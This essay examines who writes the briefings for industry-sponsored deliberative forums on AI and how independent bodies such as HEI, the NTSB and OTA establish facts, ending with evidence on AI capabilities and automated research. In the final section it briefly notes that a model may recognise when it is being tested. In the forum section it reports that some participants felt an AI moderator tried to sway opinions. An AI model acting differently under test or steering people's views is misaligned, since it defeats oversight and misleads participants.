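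Meta chose the topic. Harris, a Meta vice-president, announced the event in *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* and wrote that the educational materials had been "developed in consultation with" Stanford and the consultancy. This wording could mean that Meta wrote them and asked for advice, or that the three shared the work. Harris added that outside advisers with expertise in content moderation, virtual reality and freedom of expression had vetted the materials for neutrality.

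*Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports that more than 80 percent of the participants thought the briefing was balanced. This is only weak evidence of balance, because people new to a subject can see whether a document gives arguments on both sides but can't easily tell whether it leaves out the best argument.

The next forum, in October 2023, was about how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Meta selected Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, where it has many users. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,000 people there and found roughly 5,500 interested in taking part. It invited some of them to the forum and assigned the rest to a control group, which answered the same surveys but got no briefing and no discussion. In the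 end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 served as controls.

Participants received a 50-page information pack, then held online discussions and questioned experts over two sessions of about three hours each. Meta's AI and governance teams had set the topics with Stanford. An advisory committee vetted the pack, but Chang and colleagues don't say who drafted it. The committee also supplied many of the experts.

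The surveys also asked whether AI has a positive impact on people's lives. Meta's later forums repeated the question, including one in October 2024 on how AI agents should interact with users, which Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI* introduces, and one in November 2025 on AI glasses and other wearable devices. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) put the results together:

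| Forum | Country | Positive about AI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

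The share rose in all ten cases, so the increase probably isn't due to chance. But events outside the forums mattered at least as much. Americans arrived at the 2025 forum much less positive than those who came in 2023, and even after the discussions they were less positive than the 2023 group had been on arrival.

### What a control group can and can't show

A control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the forum. One proposal in 2023 was that chatbots should use people's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing them. American participants' support fell by 0.97 points on a ten-point scale. Support in the control group also fell, by 0.37 points, perhaps because of the news or because people had thought about the question since the first survey. The forum could therefore have caused a drop of about 0.6 points.

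Chang and colleagues compared the change among participants with the change among controls on 36 proposals in each country. The two differed significantly on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. At the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about seven significant differences in 144 comparisons. There were 30, so the forum clearly changed some opinions. The American result is much weaker, since about two of its four differences could be due to chance.

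The comparison between participants and controls is imperfect. Only 39 percent of the people YouGov invited to the forum took part, while 74 percent of the controls finished, and people willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be readier to change their minds about them. In Germany, the two groups also disagreed on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. For the question about AI's positive impact, Chang and colleagues report participants' figures without a matching comparison with controls, so the evidence that the forum caused that rise is weaker.

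Even a perfect comparison with these controls couldn't show whether the briefing was slanted, because the controls had no briefing. If opinion of AI rises by five points more among participants than among controls, a fair briefing may have corrected unfounded fears, or a slanted one may have left out good reasons for fear.

The briefing may also have had little to do with the change in attitudes. The share of American participants in the 2023 forum who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 59.5 to 71.3 percent between the surveys. Some may have become more positive because they tried a chatbot and liked it. Others may have been persuaded by someone in their group.

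Another possibility is that undecided people made up their minds. At the 2025 forum, support for letting governments decide how people use AI glasses in public rose from 31.6 to 38.9 percent, while the share who didn't know fell by about seven points. Opposition hardly changed, and the average rating didn't change significantly.

The direction of the changes is only a little more informative. Participants in 2023 turned against several practices that could be convenient for a chatbot company, such as using people's conversations without telling them. In Spain and the United States, many more came to agree that chatbots replicate biases in their training data. A briefing written purely to promote chatbots would probably not have had these effects, but the actual briefing could still have favoured the industry on other points.

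### Six companies and one briefing

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents in an industry-sponsored forum that Stanford's lab convened with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get a person's final approval.

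Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of those who vetted the briefing for balance and accuracy: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some of the vetters also answered participants' questions as experts. The main published accounts of these panels disclose much more about vetting than about drafting:

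| Panel | Who drafted the briefing | Who vetted it |
|---|---|---|
| DECC, 2014 | Apparently TNS BMRB, with advice from Chilvers | An oversight group, plus Greenpeace, iGas and others for the first workshop |
| Meta, 2022 | Unclear ("in consultation with" Stanford and the consultancy) | Outside advisers |
| Meta, 2023 | Not stated | An advisory committee |
| Meta, 2025 (AI glasses) | Not stated | An advisory committee |
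| Six companies, 2025 | Not stated | Two nonprofits and academics, among others |

Readers of these accounts can't tell who wrote the briefings. Stanford's researchers may well have, since they ran the events and have done such work for decades. Readers also can't tell whether the companies commented on drafts, what changes the vetters asked for, or whether anyone refused those changes. Each report could include a paragraph covering all of this.

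One of the vetters, the Collective Intelligence Project, advised the forum and also announced a partnership with it in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*. The group has argued that AI laboratories shouldn't be the only ones to decide how agents develop, so it doesn't simply repeat the industry's views. But a partner wants the forum to succeed, and may find it harder than an outsider to call the briefing inadequate.

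Having six sponsors prevents the briefing from becoming an advertisement for one company's product, but it does less to guard against interests the sponsors share. All six have reasons to want the public to accept AI agents, and they could all benefit if the briefing left out a problem their products have in common. Adding a sponsor that would gain from public caution, such as an insurer that has to pay for agents' mistakes, would do more to balance the briefing than adding a seventh technology company.

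A slanted or incomplete briefing could also spread further than it used to. At Meta's 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could question a chatbot before the event, and 56.5 percent used it. The organisers had given it only the briefing materials, and it answered only questions relevant to them. This kept out errors from elsewhere, but it also meant the chatbot couldn't fill gaps in the briefing. Software also moderated the discussions, and 20 percent of participants agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

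Participants at that forum learned more about what AI terms mean than about how the systems work. The share who could correctly describe frontier AI, the most advanced systems, rose from 51 to 79 percent, but only 13 percent could say what kind of data language models use, about the same as before. People with that much knowledge can still say sensibly what they want from a pair of glasses, but they would struggle to notice that a briefing had left out an important risk.

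### The case for and against sponsorship

The strongest reason to accept a sponsored forum is that the alternative may be no forum, since companies make most decisions about their products without asking the public. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* argues that large companies have led the development of AI, and that ordinary people's ethical concerns risk losing out to competition and profit. Meta's Kris Rose told Democracy Technologies that it can "only be a good thing" for the company's innovations to draw on more diverse and democratic views.

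Organisers can also point to safeguards. Stanford runs the process, outsiders vet the briefing, experts with competing views answer questions, and Stanford publishes the results, including those a sponsor might dislike. In the 2025 Meta forum, for example, only 16 percent of participants supported glasses that constantly process their surroundings and automatically determine when to record.

The critics object mainly to how the agenda is set. Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that even governments are rarely neutral when they approach such panels, and that they limit the discussion before anyone has chosen the experts or participants. Democracy Technologies added that involving private companies complicates the problem further. At the 2025 Meta forum, participants rated five answers to the question of who should decide how people use AI glasses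 in public: individuals, companies, governments, the glasses' AI assistant, or nobody. None of the five was to keep the glasses out of some public places, though a government could decide to do that.

Another objection is that the sponsor promises little in return. Meta described the 2022 recommendations as non-binding and made no commitment before the 2023 forum to act on the results. Some participants in 2023 didn't understand why Meta was consulting them. Rose said the question of commitment was fair and that people understandably wanted to see a company use the results. Governments often make no firm promise either, but voters can punish a government that ignores its panel.

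The companies also have something to gain. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* said the forum would improve "product market fit" and help build "trust and legitimacy with users". The first aim is legitimate market research, but the second is more delicate. A slanted briefing mostly hurts a company that uses the forum to design a better product, because the company learns less about what its customers want. But it could help a company that presents the result to a regulator as the public's considered opinion, so the regulator would have good reason to ask who wrote the briefing.

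### An experiment with three texts about shale gas

An experiment in the United States shows how to test a briefing. In *Would You Pay to Reduce Risks from Shale Gas Development*, Krupnick and Siikamäki surveyed 1,716 adults in Pennsylvania and Texas for the research institute Resources for the Future. They first explained how companies extract shale gas and asked people how they felt about it; 59 percent supported it and 20 percent were against.

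The researchers then randomly assigned each person one of three descriptions of the risks to read. One came from the website of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil and gas industry's trade association. Another came from the websites of environmental groups. The researchers wrote the third as a "rational middle". After answering questions about what they would pay to reduce various risks, people gave their opinion of shale gas again.

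Between 50 and 60 percent of participants didn't change their view, according to a shorter account by Krupnick for Resources for the Future. The environmental text was three times as likely to reduce support for shale gas as to increase it, while the industry text was equally likely to do either. Among people who had supported shale gas at the start, the industry text moved more towards indifference or opposition than towards stronger support. But it did win over some people who had been indifferent, about as effectively as the environmental text turned such people against shale gas.

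The middle text, a neutral description, produced slightly more opposition and slightly less support than the industry text did, so the industry text may have helped the industry a little. Without that comparison, the researchers could have concluded that industry briefings backfire and are therefore harmless. Simply reading about risks, or answering a series of questions about contaminated wells, may have made people more worried whichever text they had. Strong supporters also had little room to become more supportive.

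The comparison still depends on whether the middle text was neutral, which the researchers judged themselves. The experiment also tested short texts that people read alone, without experts to question or neighbours to argue with. Discussion might expose a slanted text, or it might spread the slant to people who hadn't read carefully. In the 2014 dialogue, people who knew only slightly more than the rest of their group sometimes influenced it surprisingly strongly.

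Krupnick and Siikamäki found that people unfamiliar with fracking were more easily swayed by what they read, whatever its source. This matters for panels on AI agents because few members will have strong views about a product they have hardly used.

### How to test a forum's briefing

An organiser could run the same kind of experiment inside a forum:

1. Settle the questions, the proposals and the experts first, so that they are the same for everyone.
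2. Commission three briefings of equal length. The usual drafters write one, informed critics of the industry write another, and a mixed group writes the third.
3. Have the same advisers check all three for factual errors.
4. Assign the briefings at random to whole discussion groups, since people in a group will tell each other what they have read.
5. Survey everyone before and after, along with a control group that gets no briefing.
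6. Publish the three briefings and all the results, with the method of analysis fixed in advance.

If the groups reached similar opinions, it would matter much less who had written the usual briefing. If their opinions differed, the organiser would know that drafting affected the result and by roughly how much, though not which briefing was the fairest. Readers could compare the texts and look for the facts that changed people's opinions.

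The main practical obstacle is the size of the forums. If an organiser compared two briefings among the 393 Americans in the 2023 forum, the margin of error for the difference would be about ten percentage points, twice the rise in positive views of AI recorded at the forum. With all 1,545 participants the margin would be about five points, and with the 6,300 people in the 2022 forum about two and a half. These rough estimates ignore the grouping of participants and any gain in precision from the first survey. Meta could therefore have tested its briefing fairly well at its largest forum with the extra work of writing a second one. Organisers of smaller forums could use the same pair of briefings several times and pool the results.

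The experiment would miss any fact that all the drafters lacked. If only the companies know how often their agents make unwanted purchases, the critics' briefing will have to omit that number too, and the groups may agree because they all lack the same information.

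## Institutions that find facts independently

Governments have set up several kinds of institution to find facts that would otherwise have to come from the companies. NICE's academic groups, which rerun drug companies' models, are an example. The institutions below take five different approaches, and it helps to ask the same questions of each:

- Who sets the question?
- Who collects the facts?
- Who pays?
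- Can it compel people to hand over evidence?
- Can it publish without anyone's permission?

### Joint funding: the Health Effects Institute

In 1977 American law began to require vehicle companies to test how their emissions affect health. Relations between the industry and the EPA were poor, and *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*, by the Health Effects Institute (HEI), describes the research that followed as "dueling, defensive science". Seeking a better way, the head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives launched HEI, a nonprofit in Boston, in 1980.

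The EPA normally pays half of the core costs of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), and makers of vehicles and engines pay the other half. HEI has funded more than 390 projects. An independent board governs it, one committee of scientists oversees the research, and another reviews the results, so the sponsors don't control the findings. Because they share the cost, neither the EPA nor the industry can easily dismiss a study as the other's propaganda.

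HEI's most important test came after 1997, when the EPA set limits on fine particles in the air. The agency had relied partly on two studies that found higher death rates in more polluted cities, one from Harvard University and one that used American Cancer Society data. Industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard and the Cancer Society asked HEI to arrange an independent re-analysis. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how it worked:

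1. HEI's board appointed nine scientists to oversee the project. It excluded anyone who had worked on the two studies, but didn't automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the EPA's limits.
2. The panel invited applications from research teams. Thirteen applied, and it chose one from Canadian universities, led by Daniel Krewski.
3. Everyone signed an agreement on access. The team had to keep the data on secure computers and return or dispose of it afterwards. The original researchers answered questions but took no part in the new analysis.
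4. The team presented its plan for public comment.
5. A separate panel reviewed the results. HEI published that panel's commentary and the original researchers' comments along with the report.

The team first checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations:

| | Harvard study | Cancer Society study |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Extra deaths in the most polluted city compared with the least, original result | 26% | 17% |
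| The same figure, recalculated | 28% | 18% |

Krewski's team found a few coding errors, which made little difference. It then tried other methods and added factors the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and the number of hospital beds in each city. The link between pollution and death remained, but it was sometimes weaker. In the Harvard data it dropped substantially once the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years. In the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team included sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

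The EPA's evidence had passed a severe check, and the critics had support for their suspicion that fine particles were only part of the explanation. But this case was easier than most in this report, because the data belonged to a university and a charity that were willing to share them. HEI has no power to demand records, so it couldn't have done the same with a company that refused to share its data.

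The work was also slow. Harvard's academic dean wrote to HEI in April 1997, and the report came out in July 2000, three years after the EPA had set its limits but in time for the agency's next review of them. HEI had been slow from the start. When GAO, Congress's auditor, examined it in 1986 for *Air Quality Standards*, HEI had completed 4 of its 49 projects.

HEI's re-analysis did not end the argument. Enstrom (2018), an epidemiologist, told the EPA that his own re-analysis of the Cancer Society data had found no robust link between fine particles and deaths. He was supporting a proposed rule that would have limited the agency's use of studies whose data weren't public. HEI's project deserves more weight than a lone critic's work because outsiders oversaw, audited and reviewed it. The project also showed that opponents of a study could have it checked without making anyone's medical records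 public.

HEI's funding has become less balanced. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that the agency's grants for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry gave about $5.3 million. If all the industry money went to that programme, companies paid about 70 percent of the combined total. The EPA's total support rose because it more than doubled its payments for HEI's separate research on energy. But the agency has begun to dismantle its research office, which is one of HEI's listed sponsors, according to The Daily Climate's *EPA plan to dismantle research office raises alarm about politicizing science*. None of this shows that HEI's results have changed,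 but it makes it harder for HEI to claim that neither side could be buying them.

### Supervised participation: air accident investigations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates about 2,000 American aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 accidents on roads, railways, ships and pipelines, with some 400 employees. It can't employ an expert on every aircraft part, so it borrows engineers from the companies that made or flew the plane. NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the arrangement:

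1. The NTSB chooses which organisations may take part, as "parties". The aviation regulator, the FAA, is always one. The others must have expertise to offer, and they can't send lawyers.
2. The parties' experts join groups led by NTSB investigators and report to the NTSB.
3. Each group's leader writes a factual report. The parties check it for accuracy, and the NTSB puts it in a public file.
4. The parties then drop out, and NTSB staff analyse the facts. A party may submit its own view of the cause, but that goes into the public file too.
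5. The NTSB's board, which has five seats, debates the final report in a public meeting and votes on the probable cause. The parties can't speak to the members during the meeting.

A manufacturer's engineers can therefore explain how a door is bolted on, but they don't decide why it came off. An airline would generally prefer the investigation to blame the plane, and a manufacturer would prefer it to blame the pilots, so each also has a reason to correct the other's facts. Plaintiffs and insurers have the strongest motive to question both companies, but the NTSB's rules exclude them, according to slides published by the National Academies.

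The NTSB can penalize companies that break its terms for taking part in an investigation. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight. That June, a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the investigation and suggested possible causes, which Boeing had promised in writing not to do. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) announced that Boeing would remain a party but lose access to the information investigators were gathering. The NTSB also said that it would summon Boeing to a hearing without letting the company question other participants, and that the agency could subpoena any records it needed. Although Boeing had helped supply the facts, the board a year later named the company's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers as the probable cause.

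An earlier Boeing case went worse. In 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators suspected that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. Boeing told them it had no studies that would prove or disprove this, but it later emerged that the company had not handed over a study of vapour in the tanks of military 747s. A subpoena would have been of little help, since the investigators didn't know the study existed.

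Critics objected that the people with the most to lose financially from a crash were helping to determine its cause (Salon 1999). The NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, commissioned a study from the research organisation RAND. The resulting report, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues 2000), found that the system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. The report also concluded that poor training, equipment and facilities seriously threatened the NTSB's ability to lead investigations. An agency with these weaknesses relies more on the companies.

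RAND wanted specialists from government laboratories and universities to become full members of the investigating teams. Seven years later they still mostly played a supporting role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The report also described heavy lobbying after American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001. NTSB staff had listed the pilot's actions and training ahead of the rudder's design as causes. The board reversed the order, which helped the airline and hurt the manufacturer, Airbus. Two members dissented, but the majority had a respectable reason for the change, since the NTSB's new recommendations were about the rudder. A former chairman said both companies had put intense pressure on members, but thought lobbying had delayed investigations without ever changing a result.

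The NTSB can't make rules. By 2007 it had issued more than 12,000 recommendations, about 83 percent of which had led to acceptable improvements, though some took many years. It asked for less flammable fuel tanks after the TWA crash, but the FAA was still only proposing a rule in 2005. The board has also been short of members recently. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring*, reported in August that Graham's departure would leave three of the five seats filled unless a new member arrived by October.

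### Staff for legislators: the Office of Technology Assessment

Few members of Congress are scientists, and they hear constantly from companies and from agencies with programmes to defend. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give members technical advice of their own. At its largest it had about 200 staff, and its budget reached roughly $22 million a year. It published some 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to lie detectors.

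Congressional committees requested most of the studies by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, decided which to approve. For each large study, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel that usually included both companies and their critics. Panel members commented on drafts but didn't have to agree with each other, and the staff remained responsible for the text. Reports generally set out several policy options without recommending one. The board could issue subpoenas and could also withhold a report.

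After President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983, OTA hired the physicist Ashton Carter to assess the technology and he had access to classified information about it. *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) concluded that the prospect of a nearly perfect shield was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it and let it stand after they supported it. Congress kept funding the programme, but its members could no longer say that everyone who had seen the classified evidence was optimistic.

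OTA's reports often took a year or two, which was too slow for many votes. Its independence also depended on the continued support of Congress, its only customer. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding OTA, and it closed that September. Critics said that it duplicated other agencies' work, and some Republicans thought it favoured Democrats, even though its board was evenly divided between the parties to prevent that suspicion.

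The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, now does part of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It tried out technology assessments in 2002 and created a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. That same year the House of Representatives approved $6 million to revive OTA, but the final budget left the money out, and the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen existing agencies instead. GAO's team is probably safer from being cut than OTA was, since Congress depends on GAO for much else. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it.

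### Public inquiry: France and Quebec

France has the developer present the facts first, then lets the public dispute them. Its national commission for public debate, the Commission nationale du débat public, began work under a 1995 law and became an independent authority in 2002. It organises debates on large projects, such as railways and power stations, while the developer can still change or drop them. The developer writes the project file and pays for the meetings. The commission can order a second opinion on any disputed point, and pays for it from its own budget so that the second expert isn't working for the developer. The commission publishes an account of the arguments without saying whether the project should go ahead. The developer then has three months to announce what it will do.

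The commission can't force a developer to release its files, but a debate can still change a project. In 2013 protesters broke up meetings about Cigéo, a plan to bury France's most dangerous nuclear waste deep underground in the east of the country. The commission moved much of the debate online and added a small citizens' panel. The panel wanted a trial period before anyone committed to full operation, and in 2014 the national waste agency agreed to begin with a pilot phase.

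A public debate is worth much less if the decision has already been made. In October 2022, France's National Commission for Public Debate opened a debate on six new nuclear reactors that President Macron had announced in February. Before the debate ended, the Senate voted for a bill to speed up their construction. The commission protested, but it had no power to make politicians wait. A second opinion on costs or safety could hardly have affected the decision by then.

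Quebec's environmental hearings office, the Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement, has stronger powers. Its commissioners can summon witnesses and demand documents, much like a judge, and they give their own conclusions. But the environment minister sets the terms of an inquiry. In 2010 the minister asked how to develop shale gas safely. The British government later framed its question about fracking in a similar way, asking how to consult people about it, not whether to allow it.

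The commissioners heard evidence from companies, officials, scientists and residents that autumn and reported in February 2011. Provincial inspectors had meanwhile found gas leaking from more than half of the 31 wells they checked, so the inquiry didn't have to rely on the industry's assurances. The commissioners concluded that nobody knew enough to answer the minister's question. They recommended a full environmental assessment first, with fracking allowed in the meantime only to supply information for it, and the government agreed.

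That was a considerable success for an inquiry given only a few months and a question that assumed the answer. But its power to demand documents was of limited help, because much of the evidence it needed didn't exist yet. A second inquiry in 2014, after the assessment, found that the benefits hadn't been shown to outweigh the costs. In 2022 Quebec banned oil and gas exploration and production, though by then climate policy and public opposition mattered at least as much as the early hearings.

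### Separation: the tobacco treaty

The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty came into force in 2005, and more than 180 countries have joined it. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines adopted in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry and public health. They advise governments to:

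- meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible;
- refuse partnerships with the industry, and any laws or policies it offers to draft;
- keep people with tobacco interests off the bodies that make health policy;
- make companies report on their products, sales, marketing, lobbying and political donations.

The guidelines keep the companies away from decisions, but officials are still supposed to get facts from the companies, through compulsory reports instead of friendly advice.

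Uganda wrote these protections into its tobacco law in 2015, and its Constitutional Court dismissed British American Tobacco's challenge to the law in 2019. Governments elsewhere often ignore them. Japan's finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, as the law requires, so the state earns dividends from the company it regulates. In the Philippines, a 2010 order required civil servants to avoid unnecessary contact with the industry, but an older law gives the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control.

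The broadest evidence comes from the *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, in which campaign groups score governments on their dealings with the industry. The 2023 edition covered 90 countries, and more had worsened than improved since the previous edition. Brunei scored best, but it has hardly any tobacco industry. The scores come from opponents of the industry and rely on public information, so a secretive government may look better than an open one. Even so, they suggest that signing the WHO's tobacco control treaty has done little by itself.

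Keeping regulators separate from the industry suits tobacco unusually well. Researchers outside the industry worked out decades ago what cigarettes do to people, and a health ministry needs little help from manufacturers to raise a tax or ban an advertisement. The ministry would also be content for the industry to shrink. But the FAA wants planes to fly safely, and it can't certify one without the people who designed it. If it dealt with Boeing the way the treaty tells governments to deal with Philip Morris, it would lose the informal explanations it needs to understand Boeing's documents, and it might ground safe aircraft or miss a fault.

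Even with tobacco, keeping officials separate from the industry is harder when the product is new. E-cigarette makers know things about their liquids and devices that outside laboratories need time to discover. Compulsory reports help only if officials know what to ask for, and strict separation makes it harder for them to find out. Former employees and independent engineers can provide some of the missing knowledge.

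### What the successes share

| | Sets the question | Collects the facts | Pays | Can compel evidence | Can publish without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Its board and scientists | Researchers it selects | EPA and industry | No | Yes |
| NTSB | The NTSB, within its legal duties | Its investigators, with company experts | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes |
| OTA | Congress | Its staff and contractors | Taxpayers | Yes, through its board | No, the board could withhold a report |
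| French commission | The developer, by proposing a project | The developer, plus any second expert | The developer, except for second opinions | No | Yes |
| Quebec hearings | The minister | Commissioners, from all sides | Taxpayers | Yes | No, but the minister must release the report by a deadline |
| Article 5.3 | Government | Government and outside researchers, plus company reports | Mostly taxpayers | Where national law allows | Yes |

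No single answer in the table explains the successes. Industry paid half the cost of HEI's re-analysis, and neither HEI nor the French commission could compel anyone to cooperate. OTA closed despite its public funding, and legal powers didn't uncover Boeing's study of fuel vapour.

The successful cases divided the work similarly. People with a stake could supply facts and point out mistakes, but somebody else drew the conclusion. Harvard's researchers explained their data to Krewski's team and then waited for the result. Boeing's engineers left before the NTSB began its analysis, and gas companies testified in Quebec but didn't write the report. In each case, the people drawing the conclusion had also seen raw data, wreckage, classified files or an inspector's readings, not just a company's summary.

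The results also came out even when a powerful party disliked them, and usually somebody had to respond. France's waste agency had to say what it would do about Cigéo, but Congress could ignore Carter's paper. Timing mattered too. The debate on new reactors failed largely because the politicians didn't wait for it.

The Quebec commissioners also dealt well with missing measurements. They treated the lack of evidence as grounds for holding back drilling, which gave the companies that wanted to drill an incentive to help produce the missing evidence.

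## Who supplies the facts about AI

The commissioners in Quebec could summon gas companies and demand their documents. Officials who deal with AI more often have to read what developers choose to publish, or what a few outside groups learn with the developers' permission. They need at least five kinds of fact:

| What policy depends on | Who supplies most of the evidence | What outsiders can check |
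|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Developers, in system cards | Released models, by running their own tests |
| Dangerous uses | Developers, from their own tests and their customers' conversations | Visible results, such as fake news articles |
| Incidents | Developers, and sometimes the victims | Traces left outside the company |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Developers, from internal records | Very little |
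| Effects on work | Employers, statisticians and academics | A good deal |

A *system card* is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and test results at release. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes the conclusions, though outsiders contribute some results. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

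A developer would struggle to exaggerate a released model's abilities for long, because anyone with an account can try it. Outsiders have more trouble spotting a danger that the card understates. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is still using the model internally. Many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

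Evidence of misuse comes largely from conversations that only the developer can read. When OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, outsiders could look up the articles the campaigns had planted but not the operators' requests to ChatGPT. Independent experiments are possible but slow. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. By the time the results came out, developers had released newer models.

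### Estimates of how much research AI does

The speed of automated research may matter most, because it affects how long governments have to prepare for everything else. It is also the subject on which governments depend most on AI companies for information. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led.

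To check that figure, an outsider would need the records of the work, the rating model's instructions for deciding what counts as leading, and a sample that people had rated separately. If Claude really led 10 percent of the work and the rater wrongly gave it credit for a sixth of the rest, the estimate would be 25 percent. But a rater that made that many mistakes in February would have reported far more than 1 percent. So if Anthropic used the same rater and instructions in both months, the rise is harder to attribute to rater error than the level is.

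OpenAI counted completed tasks instead. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October without human help, up from 23 percent in March. Task lengths are based on how long a person would take. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the rate could have risen because the agents improved or because researchers learned which tasks not to give them. The rate could also understate progress if researchers gave better agents harder work.

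Counts of computer code are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. According to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The figures alone don't show whether output jumped over the summer or the two sources measured different things.

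Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, modelled what the eightfold figure might mean for research, and a reader discussing the model pointed out that faster coding alone can raise output only so far. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to try, and that each useful piece of code still requires as much of that other work. Even instant coding could then only double their useful output. An eightfold rise in code would mean that AI had sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code was worth less. Evidence from outside the AI companies makes the second explanation plausible. MIT Sloan reported in September that, according to the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

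Outside review has already caught one error. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support its claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR called the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other later evidence supported it. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR could also draw on material from an earlier review that ordinary readers of the risk report did not have, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

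### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California, looked at the question much more closely that autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

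The central calculation went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic combines each model's scores on many tests into one number, using its own version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI.
2. METR put the models in order of date. For a model that Anthropic never released, it could use the day when most employees got access.
3. It compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

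The models' scores rose about 1.9 times as fast afterwards, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR got a ratio of 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

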